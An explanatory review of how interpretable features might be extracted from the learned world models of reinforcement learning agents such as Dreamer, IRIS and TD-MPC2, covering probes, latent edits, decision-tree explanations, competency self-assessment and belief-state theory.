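# Extracting explanatory features from the internal world models of reinforcement learning agents

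## What is a world model, and what would make one of its features explanatory?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts how the environment will change, given the agent's actions. In several well-known designs, the part of the agent that picks actions receives the world model's internal summary of the situation, a long vector of unlabeled numbers, instead of the camera image or sensor readings. That summary may hold information that no single image shows, such as where a door was or which way a ball is moving, so it is an obvious place to look for an explanation of what the agent does. In 2020, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed used features computed from observed states to explain an agent, and they conjectured that other features could come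 from the world model.

### The agent and what it can observe

The basic loop is simple. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as an image or a list of sensor readings, and updates its internal state. The policy, usually a neural network, turns that information into an action. The environment changes in response and sends back the next observation, along with a reward, which is a number that scores the step (points in a game, say). Training looks for a policy that collects a lot of reward over time, and not only at the next step. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, defines the return as the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

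$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 received 15 steps ahead counts for 0.86 now. The value function gives the return the agent can expect from a given situation if it follows its policy.

The environment state is the full condition of the environment, including whatever the agent cannot observe. An environment is fully observable if the agent's observation reveals all of this state, and partially observable otherwise. Chess is close to fully observable for a program that receives the whole board. A robot in a maze, however, sees only the view ahead and, in Murphy's example, the same image of a door could match many places in the maze, each of which may require a different action. A policy that used only the image would have to treat all those places alike, so the agent needs some summary of its past. The ideal summary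 is the belief state, which is the probability of each possible environment state given everything the agent has observed and done so far. Computing it exactly is intractable in most environments, so practical agents learn an approximate summary instead.

World models are one kind of learned summary, but researchers use the term for very different systems. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) makes a more practical distinction between explicit and implicit world models. An explicit model has a dynamics function that can be run forward step by step, while an implicit one is predictive structure inside a network, with no separate function to run. A model-free agent, which has no separate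 component for predicting its environment, could have at most an implicit world model. The designs below are all explicit.

### One step of a Dreamer model

Dreamer is the standard example. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe its third generation, DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with one set of settings. Its latent state, the vector in which the world model summarises the situation, has two parts. The recurrent state *h* is a memory carried from step to step. The stochastic latent *z* is a sampled code for the present step. With *x* for the observation and *a* for the action, one step runs as follows:

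$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{memory update:}\quad & h_t = f_\phi(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
\text{prior:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p_\phi(\hat z_t \mid h_t)\\
\text{posterior:}\quad & z_t \sim q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\\
\text{reward head:}\quad & \hat r_t \sim p_\phi(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\
\text{decoder:}\quad & \hat x_t \sim p_\phi(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\
\text{policy:}\quad & a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)
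\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose the agent has just turned left at a junction in a maze. The memory update combines the old memory, the old code and the action "left" into a new *h*, without using the new image. The model then uses *h* alone to produce the prior, a probability distribution over codes that serves as a forecast of what the new image will contain. When the image arrives, the encoder combines it with *h* to give the posterior, and the model draws the actual code *z* from that. The prior and posterior nearly agree if the corridor looks as forecast, and differ more if there is an unexpected wall. The decoder, the reward head and the policy all take *h* and *z* as input, as do a second head that predicts whether the episode will continue and the critic, a network that estimates the return.

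The code *z* is a set of categorical variables with no predefined meanings. At time *t*, *h* contains only information from earlier steps, and new information from the current image can enter only through *z*. A search for the agent's memory should therefore start with *h*.

Training decides what ends up in these vectors. One loss term rewards accurate reconstruction of the image and accurate prediction of reward and continuation. Two more terms compare the posterior *q* with the prior *p*, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

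$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}} &= \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)) \,\|\, p_\phi(z_t \mid h_t)\,]\big)\\
\mathcal L_{\text{rep}} &= \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p_\phi(z_t \mid h_t))\,]\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol sg (stop-gradient) holds one side fixed while the other is trained. The dynamics loss improves the model's predictions of the codes. The representation loss, which has a tenth of the weight, makes the codes easier to predict. Because this could produce codes that are perfectly predictable but carry no information, both terms stop acting once the divergence falls below 1 nat, about 1.44 bits.

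The reconstruction term matters most for anyone hoping to read the latent state. As Burchi and Timofte point out in *MuDreamer* (2024), it forces the information in the observations to pass through the model's hidden state. That state therefore probably contains a great deal of information, but it can also include wall textures and background clutter even if the policy has no use for them. When Hafner and colleagues blocked different training signals on 14 tasks, they found that Dreamer's performance depended mostly on reconstruction and much less on predicting reward and value. So the latent state depends largely on what the environment looks like, and only secondarily on what matters for the task.

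### Imagined rollouts

The prior lets the model run without any observations. Starting from the latent state of some recorded moment, the model repeats three operations:

$$
a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, \hat z_t), \qquad
h_{t+1} = f_\phi(h_t, \hat z_t, a_t), \qquad
\hat z_{t+1} \sim p_\phi(\hat z_{t+1} \mid h_{t+1})
$$

The model now runs without the encoder, sampling each latent code from the prior instead of the posterior. This produces an imagined rollout, a sequence of future latent states. Because each code is sampled randomly, two rollouts from the same start can differ. Dreamer trains its policy entirely on 16-step rollouts, with the critic estimating the reward beyond the last step. The decoder can turn each imagined state into an image for a person to view. Given 5 real images from a maze or of a four-legged robot, plus the list of actions, Dreamer generated the next 45 frames.

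When a Dreamer agent acts in its real environment, it samples an action from its policy without looking ahead. The imagined rollouts took place during training. An explanation such as "It turned left because it foresaw a dead end on the right" would therefore describe a calculation that the agent did not run at that moment, even if thousands of imagined dead ends had earlier shaped the policy.

### Where other designs keep their information

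DreamerV3 remained a common starting point in late 2026. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on it and on two related models, one that replaces the recurrent network with a transformer and one that replaces it with a structured state-space model. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap presented the newer Dreamer 4 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (September 2025). It has a different objective and architecture, and it learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone. Choices of objective and architecture affect what a researcher can read from an agent and what the reading means for the agent's behaviour.

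STORM (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is similar to Dreamer. It keeps a stochastic latent but models the dynamics with a transformer, so it gets information about the past through attention over earlier steps rather than from a single recurrent vector.

*Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) describes IRIS, an agent whose world model has two parts. An autoencoder turns each image into a handful of discrete tokens, and a transformer predicts the next image's tokens, the reward and whether the episode ends. The policy receives only the images that the decoder rebuilds from the tokens. It doesn't receive the transformer's internal activations, although Micheli and colleagues suggest that it could probably benefit from them. A feature in those activations can therefore affect an action only through training, by changing the imagined images, rewards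 or episode endings from which the policy learns.

DIAMOND, presented in *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024), models dynamics directly in images, without a compact code. It generates the next image by starting from noise and removing it in steps, conditioned on recent images and actions. Alonso, Jelley and colleagues chose this method to keep small visual details that discrete codes can lose, such as a distant traffic light. The agent's summary of the past is stored outside the world model, in the recurrent memory of a separate policy network.

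TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) has a compact latent state but no decoder. The latent state is trained to predict the next latent state, the reward and the value, but not the observation. The agent also plans when choosing an action. It samples many action sequences, runs each one forward in latent space, scores them by predicted reward and final value, refines the sampling and carries out the first action. An explanation such as "it foresaw a dead end" could therefore be literally true of this agent. However, its encoder processes the current input without recurrent memory, which limits what the latent state can add to that input.

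Several Dreamer variants also do without image reconstruction. MuDreamer predicts actions and values instead. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) replaces the decoder with a small linear map from the latent state to the features of the encoded image, and *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) predicts the encoder's features for the next image. Dropping reconstruction can hurt performance. In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) tested agents on Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, where DreamerV3 scores 14.5%. The score was 3.2% when they removed the reconstruction loss without replacing it, and 16.2% when they replaced it with their own prediction loss, which also uses features of the next image. These models don't normally produce pictures, but Hauri and Zenke trained a separate decoder, without letting it influence the world model, to see what the latent state retained.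 This kind of latent state probably carries less clutter than Dreamer's, though that is a guess based on the training objective, not a measured result.

### Four tests for an explanatory feature

An explanatory feature is a quantity that people can understand, that the agent's internals encode, and that helps account for what the agent does. To justify the trouble of opening up a world model, it should also earn its place beside simpler explanations. That gives four tests:

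1. People can understand the feature.
2. The latent state encodes it.
3. The policy's actions depend on it.
4. It adds something to an explanation made from observations.

A candidate feature can pass some of these tests and fail others. The fortieth entry of *h* is in the latent state by definition, and the policy may well depend on it, but people can't interpret it. The texture of a maze wall is easy to understand and probably encoded in a model trained on reconstruction, but the policy may not depend on it. The score in an Atari game may pass the first three tests, but it fails the fourth because it is already shown on the screen. "The door two corridors back is locked" could pass all four, provided that the latent state encodes it and the agent would have gone another way had the door been open.

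A faithful explanation reports what produced the behaviour, so the policy must depend on the feature it cites. Listeners cannot tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one by how convincing it sounds. The feature must also add something to what the current observation shows. A memory of something now out of sight does this, and so does a latent feature that misrepresents something visible. For example, if the model encodes the ball in the wrong place, that error may explain a missed shot that the image alone would not.

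### Probes and latent edits

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations. It is kept small because a large probe might compute the quantity itself rather than extract it from the network. In a typical case, *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) ran IRIS and DIAMOND on 10,000 frames each from the games Breakout and Pong, recorded the activations with the networks frozen, and took the true positions of the ball and paddle from the console's memory. A linear regression then learned to predict each position from the activations. The usual measure of accuracy is R², where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and negative values are worse than guessing the average. Zhang also ran the probe on an untrained model, on shuffled labels and on raw pixels. The raw-pixel probe predicted the Breakout score almost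 perfectly (0.9998), so the world model added nothing there. It failed to predict the ball's horizontal position (−1.31), although anyone looking at the screen can see the ball. Beating raw pixels therefore shows that the network has made a quantity easier to extract, not that it has revealed something an observer couldn't see. A good probe result is evidence that the latent state encodes a feature, but it doesn't show whether anything depends on that feature.

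A latent edit is a deliberate change to a latent state or activation, made to see what changes downstream. A common method reuses the probe. Its weights define a direction *w* in the space of activations, and the experimenter pushes an activation vector *u* along it by an amount α:

$$u' = u + \alpha\,\hat w$$

Almost any large enough edit to a network's activations will disturb its output, so the natural comparison is an edit of the same size in a random direction. Where the experimenter measures the effect also matters. Zhang edited activations inside IRIS and measured the change in the model's next-token predictions, which is evidence about the world model and not about the policy. To learn whether actions depend on the feature, the experimenter has to trace the edit's effect through to the action. In Dreamer this is direct, because the policy takes *h* and *z* as input. In IRIS the edited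 prediction must first be decoded into an image, so an edit that leaves the images unchanged cannot alter what an already trained policy does. It could still alter what a policy learns if it changes the predicted reward.

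## What do explanations built from observed states say, and what do they leave out?

A feature from the world model has to add something to an explanation made from observations alone, so it matters how good that simpler explanation can be. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020) studied this question in *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*, which is also the source of the conjecture about world models. They summarised an agent's behaviour in a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a prediction. Every test used a quantity computed from the observed state.

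### From positions on a grid to rules

The agent moves up, down, left or right on an 8 by 8 grid. The grid also contains a goal, three fuel pods and an adversary that chases the agent somewhat unpredictably. Everything starts in a random place. An episode succeeds if the agent reaches the goal without getting caught. Collecting pods is optional, but each one earns reward, and the goal is worth more once the agent has all three. The observed state is four maps showing the positions of the agent, the adversary, the goal and the pods, so the environment is almost fully observable.

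The agent's world model is a convolutional network that predicts the next positions of the agent and its adversary from their current positions and a proposed action. Before each move, a planner uses the model to search for the most rewarding sequence of actions. TD-MPC2 plans in a similar way, but its model predicts latent states rather than grid positions.

From each observed state, Acharya and colleagues computed 132 experiential features, their term for interpretable quantities that describe the agent's situation and may affect its behaviour. Some are positions, such as the agent's vertical coordinate. Others are distances, such as how far the adversary is from the goal, or comparisons, such as whether the agent is farther from the goal than the adversary is. Because the pods have no fixed identities, the features refer to them by their relation to everything else, for example as the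 pod closest to the goal or farthest from the adversary.

To name what the agent was doing, the researchers also picked a few milestones (reaching a pod, reaching the goal, getting caught) and labelled each time step according to the next one in the recording. When that milestone was a pod, the label depended on where the pod lay at that moment. This gave seven strategy labels: agent at goal, agent caught, unterminated episode, and four kinds of pod (closest to the agent, closest to the goal, farthest from the adversary, and unlabeled).

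Such a label records what happened next, which may not be what the agent was heading for. An agent that runs over a pod while fleeing gets the same label as one that went to fetch it. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that they use the word "strategy" loosely. A label can also change partway through a single approach, because the pod closest to the goal may become the pod closest to the agent as the agent nears it. The planner's top-ranked action sequence is better evidence because it shows where the agent was heading, at least as far as the planning horizon reaches.

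They then trained two kinds of tree. The outcome tree uses the features of the first time step to predict success or failure. The strategy tree uses the features of each time step in successful episodes to predict the label. The training algorithm repeatedly splits the examples into two groups, choosing the feature and threshold that most reduce the Gini impurity,

$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of examples in a group that carry label *k*. A group with only one label has an impurity of zero. To keep the trees readable, the researchers capped their depth and required each split to reduce impurity by some minimum amount.

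According to one rule in the strategy tree, the agent goes straight to the goal if it is closer to the goal than to the pod nearest the goal. The rule is easy to understand, but it may not be the agent's reason for acting. Acharya and colleagues define a condition as a combination of feature tests that correlates with a strategy, and they measured only prediction. Testing whether the agent's choice depends on this comparison would take an experiment, such as moving the pod a cell or two so that the comparison flips and seeing whether the agent changes course.

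### What the accuracy figures mean

The researchers trained each kind of tree twice, once on real trajectories and once on trajectories imagined by the world model, and tested all of them on real data.

| Tree and measure | Trained on real data | Trained on imagined data |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome tree, plain accuracy | 86.92% | 85.91% |
| Outcome tree, balanced accuracy | 65.86% | 63.07% |
| Strategy tree, plain accuracy | 78.36% | 75.52% |
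| Strategy tree, balanced accuracy | 43.62% | 37.76% |

Plain accuracy is the share of all test examples that the tree labels correctly, so common labels dominate it. Balanced accuracy averages the tree's success rates on each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

For the outcome tree trained on real data, the two figures together limit how high its success rate could be on the outcome it predicted less well. Its success rates on the two outcomes must add up to 131.72%. Neither can exceed 100%, and the higher one must be at least 86.92%, the tree's plain accuracy, because plain accuracy is a weighted average of the two. The lower one is therefore between about 32% and 45%. By the same arithmetic, the outcome that the tree predicted better made up at least about 81% of the test episodes, so always guessing that outcome, without looking at the grid, would have been right at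 least that often.

The gap is wider for strategies. A balanced accuracy of 43.62% beats always giving the same answer, which would score 14% on seven labels, or 20% on the five that successful episodes should contain. But the tree must be missing most examples of at least some strategies. The training method makes this likely. A perfect split lowers the impurity by 0.5 in a group where two labels are equally common, but by only 0.095 in a group where one label has a 5% share, which may fall short of the required minimum. If it does, the tree has no branch for the rare strategy and can't explain it. This is a problem because people probably ask for explanations mostly when an agent does something unusual.

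Acharya and colleagues attribute the low scores to unbalanced labels, and suggest collecting more data or rethinking the milestones. They may be right, but missing features would also lower the scores. If the agent switches strategy because of something that none of the 132 features captures, the tree cannot learn the condition, however much data is collected. Retraining with extra weight on the rare labels would help distinguish the two explanations. If the balanced accuracy stayed low, missing features would be the more likely cause.

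### The conjecture, and what "imagined" meant

Acharya and colleagues suggest, as future work, that the world model probably contains further experiential features, "not explicitly captured in the state representation", that could be extracted. They did not test this, although half of their results come from imagined data.

To produce that data, they started from a random arrangement of the grid and let the planner choose an action. They sampled a new arrangement from the world model's probabilities for the next positions of the agent and the adversary, and repeated these steps until the imagined episode ended. They then computed the same 132 features from the predicted grid states. The world model served as a substitute for the environment, and they did not examine its internal activations.

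The imagined data was still useful. Strategy trees trained on it lost less than three points of plain accuracy on real episodes, so someone could draw up rules for an agent before deploying it in a new setting. However, the two strategy trees ranked the conditions differently despite their similar accuracy, so they are different explanations of the same agent. Acharya and colleagues take this as a clue to how the model differs from the environment. It could also be chance, since decision trees often change shape when the training sample changes. Comparing two trees trained on separate batches of real data would show how much they change.

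This grid was also a poor setting for finding hidden features. The world model had no memory, so its activations could hold only what it computed from the current positions and the proposed action. That could have included a forecast of the adversary's next step, which might have been worth extracting, but not a record of something now out of sight.

### Hidden quantities in the follow-up work

The same researchers, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), later built a world model in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* with a recurrent memory and a stochastic latent, broadly like Dreamer's *h* and *z*. They used it to forecast a task's outcome so that an agent could report its competence before starting. One sample report is "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds".

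In Pusher, a simulated task, a two-jointed arm pushes a ball to a target. In one version, the researchers varied the arm's strength between 50% and 100% and hid it from the model. They graded forecasts of success with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. In this version, the recurrent model scored 0.060 and a network without memory scored 0.211.

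Arm strength would have been a very good test case for the conjecture, because people understand it, the observed state lacks it, and the experimenters knew its true value. They could have fed the model recordings of the arm at work and trained a probe to predict the strength from its memory. Instead, the paper closes by noting that the model has a latent space they had "not fully explored", and leaves to later work the question of which environmental conditions it might reveal. The good Brier score does not settle whether the model represents arm strength, because each forecast began from a single observation, from which it is hard to tell a weak arm from a strong one. A model could score well just by producing the right mix of results. Even a successful probe would not have explained the policy, because the planner that chose the actions used a separate network, so the forecasting model's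 latent state had no influence on what the agent did.

Later papers focused on uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents* (2022), a workshop paper by the same team, separated epistemic uncertainty, which more training data would reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which it would not. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, refined the method and tried it on a simulated drone. The drone's payload mass varied between flights but was not among the 17 numbers describing its state. Forecasts of whether the drone would reach a target in time had a Brier score of 0.190 with plentiful training data. With scarce data the score was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

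The researchers classed the effect of the payload as aleatoric, which is fair for a forecast made before takeoff, when the mass could be anything. But at the same thrust, a heavy drone climbs more slowly than a light one, so after a few seconds of flight a model with memory could in principle estimate the mass. The same hidden quantity can therefore be noise in a forecast made before takeoff and a candidate explanatory feature once the drone is in the air. An operator would surely rather be told that the drone will be late because its load is heavy than that it has a 60% chance of arriving on time.

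Another branch of the work comes closer to an explanation that needs the model. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, had a simulated delivery vehicle compare what it saw with what its model had predicted, using the surprise index:

$$SI(e) = \sum_{e':\,p(e')<p(e)} p(e')$$

The index is the total probability of all events less likely than the one observed. Suppose the model gives two craters in view a probability of 0.90, three craters 0.07 and four craters 0.03. Seeing three gives an index of 0.03. That is below the chosen threshold of 0.05, so the agent would recalculate its confidence and might pick another destination. When obstacles moved without warning, this agent made significantly more deliveries than one that assessed itself only at the start. An explanation such as "it turned back because there were more craters than its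 map predicted" refers to an expectation, which is not part of the current observation. But the expectation is about counts of craters and dust zones that the researchers had chosen to monitor, and the model was a copy of the simulator with an out-of-date map, so it had no learned latent state to search.

None of these papers tested the conjecture. Neither did *Symmetry Detection in Trajectory Data for More Meaningful Reinforcement Learning Representations* (D'Alonzo and Russell, 2022), which looked for symmetries in an agent's behaviour but again started from recorded trajectories. In February 2025 all three original authors co-wrote *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues), about a simulated surveillance drone that plans with a recurrent world model. The system reported very good confidence that it could visit at least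 three targets in calm air, and an even chance in strong wind. These reports come from 25 simulated flights per wind condition, scored on outcomes that a user selects, and not from the network's hidden state. The researchers themselves now include payload mass among the 18 numbers of the drone's state. Funding may help explain this direction. NASA's staff profile *Aastha Acharya* links Acharya's doctoral thesis to a programme on competency-aware machine learning at DARPA, the US defence research agency.

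### Causal chains from a list of variables

A decision tree like those from 2020 connects a situation with a strategy but doesn't show what the agent's action is supposed to achieve. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) shows this by making the world model itself readable. The model consists of links between named variables, and an explanation follows the links from an action to a reward.

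To learn the links, they take recorded transitions and test every pair of an input (a current state variable or the action) and an output (a variable at the next step). With $u_i$ for the input, $v_j$ for the output and $u_{-i}$ for all the other inputs, the rule is:

$$u_i \to v_j \iff u_i \not\perp v_j \mid u_{-i}$$

The model links an input to an output if the input helps predict the output even when all the other inputs are known. A small network for each output then learns to predict it from its linked inputs. These networks use attention to give each input a weight that depends on the action, so the model can represent that money matters for building a barracks but not for waiting. To explain an action, Yu and colleagues simulate the next few steps under the agent's policy, keep the links whose weight exceeds a threshold, and trace every path from the current state to a reward.

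In a small StarCraft II game, where the player earns a point for each marine produced within 15 minutes, the resulting chain explains why the agent builds supply depots. Depots let the agent build barracks and support more marines, barracks produce marines, and marines earn reward. In an environment designed to contain misleading correlations, the method identified 99.3% of the true dependencies, compared with 90.0% for attention without the independence tests. Agents trained with the causal model did nearly as well as agents trained with ordinary dense models.

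The StarCraft agent's policy and explanations come from the same model, which Yu and colleagues see as a safeguard of faithfulness. The safeguard is partial, because the causal chain describes what the model predicts will follow from an action, and nobody examined how the policy network arrived at that action. In a second example, a lunar lander, they fitted the causal model to an existing policy, so the chain can only describe the consequences of the lander's actions.

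Missing links are hard to interpret too. The StarCraft model has no link from the number of workers to money, although more workers do bring in more money. Yu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the agent had not tried building workers enough to reveal the connection. The lander's model has no link leading to whether the craft comes to rest, again because suitable data were lacking, but here they infer that resting is not an important consideration for the policy, which the data cannot support.

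The method also needs someone to list the variables in advance, which Yu and colleagues name as a weakness. The StarCraft interface provides hundreds of variables, too many for the tests, so they defined six by hand: workers, marines, barracks, depots, money and time. They leave learning such variables from raw observations to future work. Until then, a quantity that nobody listed cannot appear in any chain, just as a quantity missing from the 132 grid features could not appear in a tree built from them.

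An unlisted quantity can also distort the links between the listed ones. In the drone example, a heavy unrecorded payload would drain the battery faster and slow the climb, so battery level would help to predict climb rate even if it had no effect on the climb. The tests could then link the two, and the explanation for a slow climb would be a low battery.

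## What can an agent's internal state hold that its current observation lacks?

An agent with memory could work out a drone's hidden payload mass from a few seconds of flight. The belief state is the exact form of such an inference, and it depends on the agent's history, which is the full record of its observations and actions. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, give the update rule, which for finitely many states is:

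$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o' \mid s')\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o' \mid s'')\,\sum_{s} T(s'' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}$$

Here *T* is the probability that action *a* turns state *s* into *s′*, and *O* is the probability of receiving observation *o′* in that new state. The sum over *s* predicts how likely each new state is before the new observation is taken into account. Multiplying by *O* gives more weight to the states that fit the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. An agent that knows its exact belief can forget the rest of its history and still act optimally.

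### Two corridors

An adversary is waiting in either the left or the right corridor, with equal odds, and does not move. A sensor indicates which corridor, and it is right 80% of the time. The agent has to pick a corridor and wants to avoid the adversary. After the single reading "right", the chance that the adversary is on the left is

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = 0.2,$$

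so the agent should go left. After the readings "left, left, right", the equal prior odds cancel and the chance is

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.8,$$

so the agent should go right. The latest reading is "right" both times, so no rule based on the current observation can explain both choices. A decision tree like Acharya and colleagues', with only the current reading to test, would have to get one of them wrong.

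The tree is easy to repair, though, and without looking inside the agent. Let *d* be the number of "left" readings minus the number of "right" readings. Then

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + 4^{-d}},$$

and a tree that can test *d* explains both choices. The repair gets harder if the adversary moves. Suppose it has a 10% chance of switching corridors between readings. "Left, left, right" now gives 0.56 and "right, left, left" gives 0.84, although *d* is 1 in both cases. A hand-built feature would have to weight recent readings more heavily, and its designer would need to know how often the adversary moves. For an agent that sees camera images, nobody can write down *T* and *O* at all.

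### A limit on the conjecture

The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, limits what Acharya and colleagues could hope to find in a world model. Let *S* be the environment state, *H* the history and *Z* the latent state. The agent computes *Z* from *H*, plus some sampling noise that has nothing to do with the environment, so

$$I(S; Z) \le I(S; H),$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Whatever the latent state reveals about the adversary was therefore already in the history. The exact belief reaches this limit. As *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) points out, it keeps all the information about the environment that the history provides, but an agent that tried to store all of it would need an unmanageably large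 internal state.

The inequality takes the network's weights as given. Those weights came from many earlier episodes and may reflect general facts, such as how often adversaries switch corridors. Someone with the record of the current episode could therefore learn something new about the environment from the latent state, though in principle not if they also had the training data.

The case for examining the world model therefore rests on what the agent has done with its history, not on any extra knowledge of the environment. The agent keeps only a little of the thousands of images it has seen, and what it keeps is a clue to what it uses. It also summarises its history, which saves an observer from having to work out the right calculation. Sometimes the summary is wrong. After "left, left, right", an agent's latent state might encode a 0.4 chance of "left" instead of the correct 0.8. The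 agent would then go left, probably into the adversary. The 0.4 explains that choice, and nobody could derive it from the history without running the agent's own network.

### Kinds of candidate feature

How much the latent state can add depends on the kind of feature.

| Kind of feature | Example in the corridors | Could a feature built by hand from the history replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fact about the environment | The adversary is on the left | Yes, if the history reveals it and someone can write the calculation |
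| Summary of history | "Left" readings are one ahead | Yes, and usually easily |
| Expected future | The adversary will block the exit | Only with a simulator whose forecasts match the agent's |
| Uncertainty | The chance of "left" is 0.8, not 0.99 | Yes for the correct degree of confidence, no for the agent's own |
| Mistaken belief | The agent gives "left" 0.4 when the history supports 0.8 | No |

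If an agent's internal state holds a summary of its history, that summary is easy to compute directly once somebody has thought of it. *Reading the Room* (Aadithiyan, 2026) reports a confusion signal in DreamerV3's recurrent state. A discounted count of recent high-error steps explains 80% of the output of the probe that reads this signal, but the count uses the model's own prediction errors, so it can't be computed from observations alone.

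An agent's uncertainty can change its action even when its best guess stays the same. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on several small tasks, including the classic Tiger task. One of two doors hides a tiger (−100 points) and the other a treasure (+10), and the agent can listen for a noisy clue (−1 point) before choosing. If clues are right 80% of the time, opening the door that seems safer after one clue yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 points on average, so the agent should listen again. After two clues that agree, the chance of meeting the tiger falls to 1 in 17, and opening the same door gains about 3.5 points on average. An explanation that gave only the agent's best guess could not account for this difference.

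An agent's expected futures are hard to reconstruct from outside because they may never happen. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured how often a planner fails because it chose an imagined future whose high predicted value was not achieved in the environment. In a simulated kitchen task, this accounted for 18.4% of failures for a planner similar to TD-MPC2, and 31.5% of failures with a model trained mainly on reconstruction. A perfect simulator would show an observer the actual result of the chosen actions, but not the better result that the planner's model had predicted.

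If the adversary is on the left and the only reading is "right", an agent that gives "right" a probability of 0.8 is wrong about the world but has drawn the correct conclusion from its evidence. The update rule reproduces that belief, so a hand-built feature can replace it. Only errors in the agent's own inference can't be reproduced this way. To recognise such an error, a researcher needs to compare the agent's belief with the one the evidence supports, which is rarely available outside small test environments.

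### Why training may leave a feature out

The latent state may lack a feature that would make a good explanation, because training keeps information that lowers the loss, and different losses need different information. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) describes how these requirements are related. An exact belief state is enough for both predicting observations and choosing actions, provided that the environment's dynamics and rewards are known. But a learned state that is good enough for prediction may lose distinctions that affect reward, and a compact state that is good enough for control may drop visual detail.

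Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that dropping detail can be the right choice for an agent with limited capacity. Planning often relies on the Bellman update, which estimates the value of a state from the reward and the value of whatever state comes next:

$$\mathcal T_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb E_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim p}\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big]$$

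Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies π and functions *v*, if they produce the same Bellman updates. A model that predicts a blue room instead of the actual red one passes this test as long as both rooms have the same value. Adding policies and functions to the set can rule out more models, and a varied enough set leaves only the true one. Grimm and colleagues cite MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as a success of this approach. An observer might be unable to recover the room's colour from such a model.

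In the corridors, a latent state trained only to predict the value of the situation could lose information the policy needs. By symmetry, "adversary on the left" and "adversary on the right" have the same value for an agent that can dodge either way, so the latent state could merge them even though they call for opposite actions. Training it to predict the value of each action would keep them distinct.

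A model trained to predict observations can give nearly the same latent state to futures that look alike but have different consequences, a problem Zhou and Zhang call counterfactual collapse. One of their tests is a maze whose corridors share the same textures. They measured how well distances between imagined latent futures separate action sequences with different outcomes from those with the same outcome, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained mainly on reconstruction scored 0.58. Their own model, which has an extra loss that pushes futures with different outcomes apart, scored 0.86, and its success rate in the maze was 78.9%, against 67.3% for the best alternative. However, the extra loss used outcome labels from the simulator's hidden state, so the researchers had to know in advance which distinction mattered and be able to supply its true value.

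### How close trained networks come to the true belief

*Biased Dreams* (2026) describes the type of model used in Dreamer as representing a belief state through *h* and *z*. The model is designed to do this, but a trained one may fall short. Researchers can only check this in tasks where they can calculate or closely approximate the true belief, so most of the evidence comes from small environments and networks simpler than Dreamer's.

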